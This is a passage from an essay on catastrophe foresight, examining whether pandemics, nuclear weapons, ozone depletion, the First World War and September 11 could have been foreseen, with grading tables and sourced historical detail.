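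The figure of 200 deaths was based on SARS. Another version of the assessment, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), assumes 2,000 cases and the death of up to 10% of patients, as in the 2003 outbreak. But people with SARS rarely passed it on unless they were visibly ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them, whereas people with COVID-19 often spread it while they felt well. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that the inquiry called the use of SARS as a template "a significant error" because it suggested to planners that only influenza could spread well enough to cause a pandemic. The assessors had, however, marked their confidence in the estimate of impact as low.

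Economists had published similar odds. In December 2017 Fan and colleagues cited a modelling exercise for the insurance industry that put the chance of an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5–1% a year. They estimated that influenza pandemics, mild and severe, would kill an average of 720,000 people a year in the long run, or about one person in 10,000. Most years would have no pandemic deaths, and rare, very deadly years accounted for most of the expected total.

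Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) reached a comparable answer from a longer historical record in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They collected 395 epidemics from between 1600 and 1945 and measured each one's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. Among the larger epidemics, the number exceeding a given intensity is inversely proportional to that intensity raised to the power 0.71. An epidemic ten times as intense is therefore only about five times as rare, whereas it would be practically impossible if intensities followed a bell curve. They combined this curve with the number of epidemics that broke out between 2000 and 2019, and estimated that one as intense as COVID-19 should occur about every 59 years, or with a probability of 1.7% a year. If lockdowns and other measures prevented seven out of eight deaths, as they may have in some countries,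 COVID-19 without those measures would have been as intense as an epidemic expected every 209 years. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was expected every 91 years at the time but would be expected every 400 years now, because new epidemics broke out less often in the recent period.

Marani and colleagues published their study in August 2021, so it cannot count as a forecast of COVID-19. But apart from the pandemic's death toll, everything they used was available in libraries in 2019.

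### Who was paying attention

In November 2019, a few weeks before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cluster of cases, 232 actuaries and other risk managers answered an annual questionnaire. Rudolph (2020), in *13th Survey of Emerging Risks*, reports that five of them (2%) named pandemics as the risk with the greatest current impact. Respondents could also choose up to five emerging risks from a list of 23, and 22% chose pandemics, which tied with regional instability for eighth place. Climate change came first with 54%.

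Carrier Management (2020) describes a poll, run from 17 December 2019 to 19 January 2020, in which insurance executives ranked cybersecurity as the most dangerous risk of the coming year. Pandemics had topped a similar list of extreme risks in 2013 but had not appeared in the rankings since.

These surveys measured how actuaries ranked pandemics against other listed risks, so they don't prove that nobody saw COVID-19 coming, as is sometimes claimed. The actuaries didn't have to think of pandemics themselves, because the survey form listed them. They also weren't obviously wrong to rank other risks higher. If the chance of a pandemic is 3–4% a year, a manager who worries more about hackers will be right in most years. The actuaries had some sense that they were neglecting pandemics, which tied for third place among the risks they thought deserved more attention over the next twenty years.

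The surveys do show how quickly concern about pandemics fades after an outbreak. The share of respondents who put pandemics among their five emerging risks was 30% in 2009, the year of swine flu, and 12% in 2012. It returned to 30% in 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, then halved within two years. In the survey after COVID-19 arrived, 45% named pandemics as the top current risk, according to The Actuary's *An Evolving Emerging Risk*. At least among officials, concern was still high in June 2026, when Britain's health security agency, UKHSA, still considered respiratory infections with pandemic potential the greatest risk to the country's health.

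### "No evidence" of human transmission

The best-known failure of foresight over COVID-19 came after the outbreak had begun. WHO's *Novel Coronavirus* (2020), a bulletin of 12 January, reported "no clear evidence of human to human transmission". Two days later WHO repeated this in a tweet, attributing it to preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities. Many journalists brought up the tweet again in March, including Givas (2020) in *WHO haunted by January tweet saying China found no human transmission*.

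WHO's staff were less confident than its tweet suggested. On the same day, Maria Van Kerkhove of WHO told journalists that limited transmission between people was possible, perhaps within families, and that WHO was preparing for a wider outbreak (China Daily, 2020). On 16 January WHO acknowledged that some patients had no apparent link to the seafood market where the outbreak seemed to have started, so it could not rule out limited spread between people. Science Chronicle (2020) argued that a case in Japan already showed such spread. On 23 January, WHO's advisers reported in the *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) that human transmission "is occurring" and that each patient was infecting 1.4 to 2.5 others on average, where any number above one means that an outbreak will grow.

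That day WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told reporters that WHO knew of no case in another country where one person had infected another, "but that doesn't mean it won't happen" (The Pioneer, *No evidence of virus spread between humans outside China*). People who took the earlier statement to be reassuring left out this qualification.

The episode is a small example of how a risk gets dismissed. Investigators had looked for spread between people and had not clearly found it, and much of the public concluded that it was not happening. But the investigators had 41 known patients, a couple of weeks and information that came through the Chinese authorities, so they could easily have missed it. SARS had also spread between people, which was a strong reason to expect that this virus would too. Still, the mistake was a misreading of early data rather than a failure to imagine the scenario,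 since officials had mentioned it when they said they had no clear evidence for it.

### Was COVID-19 a black swan?

Frankel recounts in Project Syndicate that President Trump called the COVID-19 crisis "unforeseen" and said nobody had thought it would be a problem. Many commentators also called the pandemic a black swan, which annoyed Taleb. *Leadership and decision-making under uncertainty* quotes him calling a pandemic a white swan, an event that is certain to happen eventually. Boyd prefers "black elephant", Vinay Gupta's term for a disaster that experts widely predict but everyone else passes off as a black swan once it happens.

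The podcaster Tiger Gao makes a better case than Trump did that COVID-19 was unpredictable (Gao, in *Was Covid-19 NOT a black swan event?!*). He points out that prominent people warn about a dozen catastrophes at any time, including nuclear war, bioterrorism and AI. If one happens, somebody can always say they predicted it, but a government that heard all the warnings had no way of knowing which to act on. Most of the people in charge did not expect a pandemic in 2020, and even those who did could not have foreseen what followed, from the fastest stock market crash in history to record share prices a few months later.

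In October 2019, before COVID-19 was identified, *On the Emergence of Cryptococcus gattii in the Pacific Northwest*, a paper about a fungus, described many major outbreaks as black swans because nobody can predict how they start. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 may have begun with sick bats in a hollow tree where children played. New strains of influenza will certainly appear, but nobody can predict which ones or where.

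Both sides are largely right about the facts, since one is describing the kind of event and the other its date and details. But COVID-19 does not meet Taleb's definition of a black swan, because the past did point convincingly to the possibility of such an event. Gao's argument explains why correct warnings went unheeded, and it is a good reason not to give too much weight to any single item on a long list of dangers. It does not support the claim that someone searching in 2019 would have found nothing.

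One popular piece of evidence against the black swan view should be set aside, though, because it dates from after the pandemic began. In June 2023, Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness, told the inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

### What a brief search would have found

The grades below are for a search shortly before each pandemic.

| | Black Death (1340) | Influenza (1917) | HIV (1975) | COVID-19 (November 2019) |
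|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Mechanism | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Probability | No record | No record | No record | Yes |
| Scale | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Date | No | No | No | No |
| Layperson, one hour | Probably | Possibly | Probably not | Probably |
| Specialist, one hour | Probably | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Team, several months | Probably | Probably | Possibly | Probably |

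HIV is therefore a better example than the Black Death of how a sensible search can fail. Of the four pandemics, it is the only one that a specialist would probably have missed after an hour's thought, although the 1972 textbook did leave open the possibility of an unpleasant surprise.

The cases differ mostly in whether something similar had happened before. In 1917, anyone who remembered the influenza pandemic of 1889 could have thought of another, and a good memory would have been more useful than a brilliant attempt to reason from first principles about how millions of people might die. HIV had no such precedent. To imagine it, someone would have had to combine facts about syphilis, hepatitis and sheep into a disease that nobody had seen, and very few people are ingenious enough to do that.

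Precedents can also mislead, as they did in the British estimate of 200 deaths. The assessors relied on one outbreak because it involved the same family of viruses. They should also have consulted the history of influenza, which they had on file and which was a better guide to how far a respiratory disease could spread.

This removes the most popular examples from the historical reply, but it gives little support to someone dismissing a speculative extinction risk. A search would have caught the three pandemics by relying on precedents, and a speculative risk by definition has none. HIV is the closest match to such a risk, but one case is too few to give a detection rate.

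### How far these pandemics were from extinction

COVID-19 killed about 0.3% of the world's population. Over more than forty years, HIV has killed a number of people equal to 0.5% of the current world population. Even in the Black Death, around half of Europe's population survived.

In Hallett's table, no disease both reached nearly everyone and killed most of its victims. Influenza infected more than 90% of the world in 1918 and the years after, but killed at most a tenth of those who fell ill. Ebola killed 63% of its patients in West Africa, but there were fewer than 29,000 of them. This pattern may be partly luck. The British assessors noted that there is no firm evidence of a trade-off between how easily a disease spreads and how deadly it is. They also worked out a worse variation in which influenza kills 10% of the sick, which would kill 3.28 million people in Britain and leave 95%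 of the population alive.

Extending the curve gives more alarming figures. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's people should occur more often than once in 12,000 years, even if a vaccine were ready within a year. But the most intense epidemic in their records, the 1918 influenza, killed about 0.6% of humanity per year. A disease that killed half of humanity in a year would be nearly ninety times as intense, and no data show whether the curve holds at that level.

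In 1833, an anonymous reviewer dismissed the risk of another Black Death much as people dismiss extinction risks today. His review, *The Black Death in the Fourteenth Century*, discusses a history of the plague, which he believed had killed a quarter of the people of the Old World in four years. Reason "tells, or seems to tell, us" that such a thing will not happen again, he wrote, unless God specially wills it or the world sinks back into its old condition. In the nearly two centuries since, no pandemic, including the 1918 influenza, has come close to killing a quarter of the population, which is what he had ruled out. The claim that no natural disease will kill every human being (an engineered one is a different matter) is safer than his, and none of these four pandemics counts against it.

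## Dangers from new technology: nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

Nuclear weapons and ozone depletion are closer to today's speculative risks than any of the pandemics, because they had no historical precedent. Old chronicles described plague, but anyone who feared an atomic bomb before 1945 had to argue from physics, and anyone who worried in 1974 that the chemicals in refrigerators might damage the ozone layer had to argue from chemistry.

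### Atomic weapons before fission

The idea of an atomic weapon appeared within a few years of the discovery of radioactivity in 1896. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces it through forty years of lectures, letters and newspapers. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that perhaps lacked only a detonator. In 1915 he estimated that a pound of matter would equal 150 tons of dynamite if it released its energy all at once. Laypeople could also have met the idea in fiction. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities, and by 1938 Anatole France, Harold Nicolson and J. B. Priestley had included atomic destruction in novels too.

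Physicists agreed that atoms contained the energy but did not know how to release it. Soddy pointed out in 1904 that a radioactive atom does not set off its neighbours when it breaks up. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit for the energy of single particles), far more than the proton had carried. But only about one proton in a hundred million split an atom, and accelerating the others used more energy than the splits released.

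In September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. This qualified claim was true, but an American newspaper ran the story under the headline "Atom-Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told", which left out the qualification, much as people later did with WHO's statements about human transmission. Several American scientists agreed with Rutherford, but H. H. Sheldon of New York University did not. He was unwilling to believe that the discovery of new principles had ended.

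Other reasons for confidence were worse. Rutherford told a friend in 1922 that he slept soundly because, on a planet as old as the Earth, atoms would have set one another off long ago if they could. That is a fair argument against ore exploding in the ground, but it does not cover materials that people might purify or make. The American physicist Robert Millikan was convinced that the Creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork".

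Millikan was responding to warnings that were partly wrong. Rutherford had joked in 1903 that a suitable detonator might turn the whole globe into helium, and in 1922 the chemist Francis Aston mentioned the possibility that all the water on earth might detonate at once, though he thought it too remote to take seriously. A similar fear arose during the war, that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. So people who thought about atomic energy before 1933 had identified both a real danger, bombs that destroy cities, and a false one, the explosion of the planet. Millikan was right to dismiss the idea that scientists could blow up the globe, but he went on to conclude that humans could do no "titanic physical damage".

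### Szilard's failed search

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had left Germany in 1933 shortly after Hitler came to power, had read Wells and was bothered by Rutherford's remark. He soon thought of a way around the problem of poor aim. Neutrons, which Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had identified in 1932, carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could produce four, and the four could produce eight. After 80 doublings there would be about as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

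Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in the spring of 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, credits him with predicting that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. It also finds that the patent achieved little, since it neither hid the idea nor brought it to the military's attention, whichever he intended.

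Szilard also had no element that would work. He thought beryllium would and later hoped indium would, but neither did. He wanted to test the elements to find one that behaved as he needed, but British physicists were not enthusiastic about the project. In late December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium struck by neutrons yielded barium, an element little more than half as heavy. A month later, Szilard cabled London to disregard his letter.

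Szilard's case is a better example of a failed search than the imaginary European of 1340. He knew exactly what he was looking for and had the training and motive to find it. The danger was real, yet after five years he was ready to turn to other things. But he had good reason to know that his search was incomplete, because nobody had run the tests he wanted.

In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium without realizing it. They had fired neutrons at it and thought they had probably made heavier elements. According to Badash and colleagues, physicists missed this because no one was prepared to believe that an atom could break off large pieces. All the optimistic forecasts had relied on making known processes more efficient. The German chemist Ida Noddack did suggest in 1934 that Fermi's uranium might be breaking into large fragments, but her colleagues paid almost no attention. Badash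 and colleagues are therefore not quite right that nobody seems to have speculated about heavy atoms splitting.

### From fission to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Over Christmas 1938, Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled Germany, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. This process, fission, released about 200 million electron volts, many times more than ordinary radioactive decay. By April 1939, experiments in Paris and New York had shown that each fission also released more than one neutron on average, which was what Szilard had been looking for.

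Newspapers picked up the story immediately, and some described craters where New York had been. Badash and colleagues conclude that anyone who could read, physicist or not, could have learned in 1939 that an atomic bomb was conceivable. Specialists disagreed about whether anyone could build one. Niels Bohr reasoned in April that it would take a country's entire effort. The British physicist George Thomson thought a uranium power source had an even chance and an explosive was much less likely, but still considered it worth investigating. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought nobody could make a bomb. By Szilard's later account, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at 10%, to which their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

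Two refugees in Birmingham made the argument that changed British minds. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) accepted the usual objections to a bomb and looked for a case that those objections did not cover. They reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. In a block of it, too many neutrons slow to speeds at which uranium-238 absorbs them, so the reaction dies out.
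2. Mixing the uranium with water slows the neutrons further, which makes them better at causing fission. The reaction would probably still die out.
3. Even if it kept going, it would be too slow for a bomb. The neutrons would need at least a ten-thousandth of a second to multiply, and the heat would burst the device before much uranium had split. The result would be no worse than an ordinary explosive.
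4. In nearly pure uranium-235, fast neutrons would cause fission without any need for water, and would multiply in about four billionths of a second, at least 25,000 times as quickly. Much of the energy would come out before the metal flew apart.

Frisch and Peierls wrote that nobody had apparently considered this last possibility seriously. They estimated that 600 grams of uranium-235 would sustain the reaction, so a bomb might need about a kilogram. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern figure for sustaining the reaction as about 46 kilograms. Their estimate was too low because they overestimated how readily uranium-235 splits. They also put the likely blast at 1,000 tons of dynamite, enough to destroy the centre of a big city. They were right that a bomb could do this, though the Hiroshima bomb was roughly fifteen times as powerful as they estimated.

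The mistake about the mass made their case look stronger than it was. Their proposed plant of 100,000 tubes would produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, so the 600 grams would take six days, but 46 kilograms would take well over a year. A team with perfect data might have found the same scenario and judged it less plausible.

When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction early in 1939, Frisch wrongly concluded from the existence of uranium deposits that it could not happen, much as Rutherford had reasoned in 1922. The knowledge he needed to correct himself was mostly available within a few months. In 1940, he and Peierls asked about pure uranium-235 and did the calculation. By then, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the scientists who set out to build such a bomb knew that it might have tremendous implications.

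### "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen"

In May 1940, two months after the secret memorandum, *Scientific American* published *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen*, an article by the science writer Jean Harrington. It described public fears that uranium samples at Columbia University might blow up New York, and then an experiment that seemed to rule this out.

Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had placed a large mass of uranium under water and supplied it with neutrons. Some uranium atoms split and released neutrons that split a few more, but each generation of neutrons was smaller than the one before. If each generation were 80% as large as the last (an invented figure), 1,000 neutrons would dwindle to about a dozen after twenty generations.

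Harrington attributed this to the new neutrons moving too fast to have much effect on other atoms. The notes to Harrington's article on the website Fermat's Library give a better explanation, that the hydrogen in ordinary water absorbs neutrons and so removes them from the reaction. Heavy water or very pure graphite would have slowed the neutrons while absorbing far fewer of them, and uranium richer in uranium-235 would also have helped. In December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago used graphite to run a chain reaction in natural uranium.

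The French physicists had warned that their result might hold only for the conditions of their experiment. Harrington reported the warning, but added that most scientists thought the result "very likely true in general". The experiment did not support this view, because the team had tested only one arrangement of uranium and water, and a bomb-maker could use another.

Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, discusses the article in a blog post with the same title, *Don't Worry – It Can't Happen*, because it reminds him of claims that AI will stay safe. He lists three conditions under which such reassurance would hold:

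- nobody can change the conditions under which the bad result failed to occur;
- the finding extends smoothly to conditions that nobody has tested;
- the thing shown to be impossible is relevant to the danger.

He joins the conditions with "or", but relevance seems necessary whether or not the others hold. By his account, the first two conditions were not met in 1940. Engineers could replace the water with a better moderator, the material that slows the neutrons. They could also make plutonium, an element that is almost absent from nature and whose behaviour nobody could infer from a tank of natural uranium.

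The article arguably failed the test of relevance too. Frisch and Peierls had calculated that a reaction using water would be too slow for a bomb even if it worked, so that reaction's failure was weak evidence about whether a bomb was possible. Some reassurances do pass, such as the law of conservation of energy, which rules out a perpetual-motion machine of any design.

A diligent reader searching a library in May 1940 could have found Harrington's article but not the memorandum, which was secret. This is a real example of Nielsen's point that people who think of a way a disaster could happen may sensibly keep it to themselves.

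### CFCs and the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which are poisonous and sometimes leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, found a replacement, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These do not burn, are not poisonous at ordinary concentrations, and react with almost nothing. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated the first two properties to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in aerosol cans and foam.

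Midgley had checked for the dangers that people knew about. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also caused the trouble, because a gas that reacts with nothing stays in the air for decades. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock and his colleagues reported finding CFCs throughout the air over the Atlantic, and wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard", which was correct as far as breathing them was concerned.

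Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, asked where the gas would eventually go. They published their answer in 1974. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of this light, and then gives it up to another loose oxygen atom:

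Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the reactions unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Paul Crutzen had shown in 1970 that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a similar cycle, so much of the chemistry was already published. But nobody had yet connected it to the gases used in refrigerators and hairspray.

Molina and Rowland were right about the mechanism, but the damage appeared where neither they nor anyone else expected it. Scientists had predicted that the ozone layer would thin gradually over the whole planet, with the greatest loss about 40 kilometres up. Their estimates of the eventual loss changed as they measured the reactions better. The American National Academy of Sciences estimated it at about 16% in 1979, but at only 2–4% in a 1984 report.

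In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. Nobody had predicted so large a loss, or one concentrated over Antarctica. The models had mainly covered reactions between gases. But in the Antarctic winter, reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone when the sun returns.

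The forecast was useful even though it was wrong about the location and size of the ozone loss. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and chemists already suspected CFCs when the hole appeared. Only two years later, in 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production. Collections of famous surprises tend to leave out prevented disasters like this one.

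Luck also limited the damage to the ozone layer. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had happened to adopt bromine compounds instead of CFCs, an ozone hole could have formed everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

### Grading the two cases

Each case has grades for two dates, because a single discovery changed what a search could find. Nuclear weapons are graded for the summer of 1938, before the discovery of fission, and for the end of 1939. Ozone depletion is graded for 1973, before Molina and Rowland's paper, and for 1984, before scientists reported the ozone loss measured at Halley Bay.

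| | Bomb (1938) | Bomb (1939) | Ozone (1973) | Ozone (1984) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Mechanism | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Probability | No record | Partly | No record | Partly |
| Scale | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Date | No | Partly | No | No |
| Layperson, one hour | Possibly | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Specialist, one hour | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not | Probably |
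| Team, several months | Possibly | Probably | Possibly | Probably |

The atomic bomb is the only case so far in which the layperson does better than the specialist. Both would have heard of atomic bombs in 1938, but the specialist also knew why every proposed method of releasing the energy failed, and so would probably have dismissed the idea. I don't think this is a general reason to trust novelists over physicists, since the same literature also described the planet exploding. But it does mean that an expert's claim that something is impossible deserves a closer look when it is based on the failure of known methods.

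The ozone case in 1973 is more like HIV. The relevant facts had been published, but in different specialities, and someone who spent an hour imagining disasters would have been unlikely to start with refrigerators. The team gets a "possibly" because Molina and Rowland took only a few months to identify the danger. But they began by asking what happens to CFCs, a much narrower question than what might go badly wrong with the world.

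### Were the last century's dangers foreseeable?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask the reader to imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, a pace they think AI could bring about. They argue that many of that century's major challenges were "not even close to foreseeable in advance", even for someone trying hard. They expect the same to be true of the future, because most new technologies may be ones nobody has yet imagined, and new concepts are even harder to predict.

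The atomic bomb is on their list of the century's inventions, but it is a poor example of an unforeseeable one. Wells's novel had been in print for eleven years by 1925. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that people would inevitably gain control of atomic energy, perhaps soon or perhaps after a century, and asked whether they would use it to destroy themselves. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought atomic energy could annihilate humanity, though he expected people to reach the moon first.

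The ozone hole supports MacAskill and Moorhouse better than nuclear weapons do. In 1925 CFCs were not yet in use, and no amount of effort would have let anyone predict a hole over Antarctica. By 1974 two chemists could describe most of the danger. So how much people can foresee depends heavily on how far ahead they are looking, and MacAskill and Moorhouse chose a very long horizon. They also claim only that "many" challenges were unforeseeable, which a few counterexamples do not refute. But they do not go through the challenges one by one, and the evidence they cite is a scoring of predictions that three science-fiction writers made. It measures how good those writers were rather than what a wider search could have found.

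The fact that a few specialists saw a danger also does not show that it was foreseeable. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, argue that small groups who are not easily swayed by other people's opinions have often been the first to identify risks. Their examples are the ozone chemists and Clair Patterson, who drew attention to the spread of lead in the environment. Both were right, but Yang and Sandberg do not count the equally stubborn groups who were wrong. Someone trying to judge the danger of atomic energy in 1930 could have consulted Soddy or Millikan, but both had Nobel Prizes, and their credentials would not have shown which of them to believe.

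Even an accurate prediction may come too late to use. The first atomic test took place six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and the ozone hole was reported eleven years after Molina and Rowland's paper warned of damage to the ozone layer. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a scenario in which a century of technological progress takes place in a decade. The first interval then shrinks to around 200 days, and by the same arithmetic the second would shrink to thirteen months.

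## War, terrorism, financial collapse and a nuclear accident

Hardly anyone had imagined HIV or the damage from CFCs before they appeared. Other catastrophes surprise people who had read about them beforehand, so it helps to record what went wrong in each case:

- the scenario was missing, because the people searching had not thought of it;
- it was underrated, because they had thought of it but gave it too low a probability;
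- it was ignored, because they had a serious estimate in hand and did not act on it.

If a search missed a scenario, that is direct evidence that a search can fail to find a danger. Leahy's mistake with the atomic bomb was to underrate a scenario. If people ignored a scenario that had been found, the search worked, and the mistake was in how they responded.

The fact that an event happened does not prove that people underestimated its probability. A forecaster who gives each of twenty unrelated disasters a 5% chance should expect one of them to occur. To show that 5% was too low, a reviewer has to find a fault in the data or reasoning behind the estimate.

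### The First World War

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, spent eight years studying what a war between the great powers would be like. The English abridgement of his work, *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), opens with an interview in which he names the likely sides: Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy against France and Russia. He argued that new rifles let a soldier fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and that a hundred men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed 300 yards of open ground. He concluded that everybody would dig in, battles would last for days without a result, and the armies would reach a stalemate. The war would then become a test of which economy could bear the strain, ending in "the bankruptcy of nations and the break-up of the whole social organisation".

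This was one of the best forecasts of the war. It described the Western Front remarkably well, and four empires did break up. Bloch's main mistake was expecting armies to stop attacking after one or two slaughters, when in fact generals kept ordering attacks for four years. He also called such a war "impossible", meaning that nobody could win it and that any attempt would be suicide.

The journalist Norman Angell is wrongly remembered for claiming that war was impossible. His bestseller *The Great Illusion* (1910) argued that conquest no longer pays, because modern economies depend on one another. Alex de Waal, in the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On*, complains that people widely misread the book this way. Angell had already corrected them before the First World War, writing in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912) that "War is not impossible" and that the illusion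 lay in its benefits, not its likelihood. A better example of a failed forecast comes from Henry Noel Brailsford, a British critic of the arms industry, who believed that there would be "no more wars among the six great powers".

Investors had money at stake, so their behaviour is more informative than most people's opinions. The historian Niall Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, examined government bonds in the summer of 1914. When investors fear for a bond they sell it, so its price falls and its yield, the annual interest as a share of the price, rises. These were the yields on British consols, which had no repayment date:

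| Date in 1914 | Yield | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 3.33% | |
| 3 July | 3.31% | Assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand (28 June) |
| 17 July | 3.29% | |
| 24 July | 3.33% | Austrian ultimatum to Serbia (23 July) |
| 31 July | 3.55% | Austria at war with Serbia, Russia mobilising |

The yield fell slightly in the three weeks after the assassination. Russian bonds yielded 4.13% every week from early June to 24 July, and only Austrian yields had risen much by then. Ferguson could find no mention in an English newspaper of possible financial trouble from the crisis until 22 July, on page 19 of *The Times*.

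These yields give a rough idea of how little investors had changed their minds. In the week to 24 July, eleven days before Britain entered the war, the price of consols fell by about 1.2%. Bloch had estimated that war would cut the price of securities by 25 to 50%. If investors accepted even his lower figure, they thought war about five percentage points more likely than a week earlier. Consols had lost about 9% by the end of the year, and an investor who foresaw that smaller loss would have raised the probability of war by 13 points.

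Investors knew what a war would do to them. *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson 2005) quotes an 1885 forecast in *The Economist* that in a war governments would borrow heavily, gold would leave London, and Russia would face bankruptcy and possibly revolution. But by 1914, the great powers had kept the peace among themselves for over four decades, as *The Fraying Bonds of Peace* (Mulligan 2026) points out, and crises over Morocco and the Balkans had passed without a general war. A later article, *Political risk and the international bond market* (Ferguson 2006), tries to explain why political events moved London bond prices much less after 1881 than before.

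Ferguson concludes that the war was "not quite" a black swan. Readers had enjoyed stories about a German conquest of England, but nobody could attach a probability to one. There is some evidence that investors were more alert than he suggests. Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025), in *Canary in a Coal Mine*, looked for breaks in bond prices before 1914 and found signs that investors had begun to anticipate major wars because of regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans. If so, they were uneasy in general but slow to react in July 1914. They probably still underrated the risk of war. The main evidence is that prices moved so little even after the ultimatum.

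The Second World War, one of the two usual examples in the reply from history, was much less of a surprise. London investors sold German bonds almost from the moment Hitler became chancellor in 1933. On 1 October 1938 *The Economist* wrote that few people in the City could have failed to see "the strong possibility" of a war involving Britain. Even the *Financial Times*, which supported appeasement, expected such a war to be more destructive than the last. Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, secretly told his staff in 1936 to prepare for war, though in January 1939 he still doubted that it would come that year. A thoughtful person looking for a scenario just before this war would easily have found it.

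### September 11

After the attacks of 2001, President George W. Bush said that nobody in his government could have envisaged people flying aeroplanes into buildings. But Frankel writes in *Black Swans Like COVID-19 are Forecastable* that experts had warned of exactly this, and the 9/11 Commission found many earlier plots and exercises that involved the idea. According to *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the Commission's report, the Algerians who hijacked an airliner in 1994 may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a captured conspirator told the Philippine authorities that he had discussed flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA. In August 1998 American intelligence received a report, which nobody could confirm, that some Libyans wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center.

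Some officials had rehearsed a version of the September 11 attacks. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief, ran an exercise in which terrorists filled a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Military planners later considered adding a hijacked airliner that hits the Pentagon to an exercise about a war in Korea. They dropped the idea because it seemed unrealistic and would distract from the war.

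The most revealing document is an August 1999 paper in which security analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among a few main scenarios but judged it unlikely. They assumed that Osama bin Laden wanted to free prisoners, and hijackers who kill themselves cannot bargain for anyone's release. There was already good reason to doubt that assumption, because al-Qaeda had used suicide truck bombs the year before without demanding anything. A reader could have found this fault in 1999, so the judgment that the analysts underrated the scenario does not rest on hindsight alone.

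Other people missed the danger altogether. In 1996, after an airliner exploded off New York, President Clinton set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore to find weaknesses in aviation security. Of all these cases, it is the closest to a real team with several months to work. Its members consulted experts inside and outside government at length, but they concentrated on bombs in luggage, and their report did not mention suicide hijackings. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that he owed his awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence reports. One of those novels, published in 1994, ends with a pilot crashing a jumbo jet into the Capitol.

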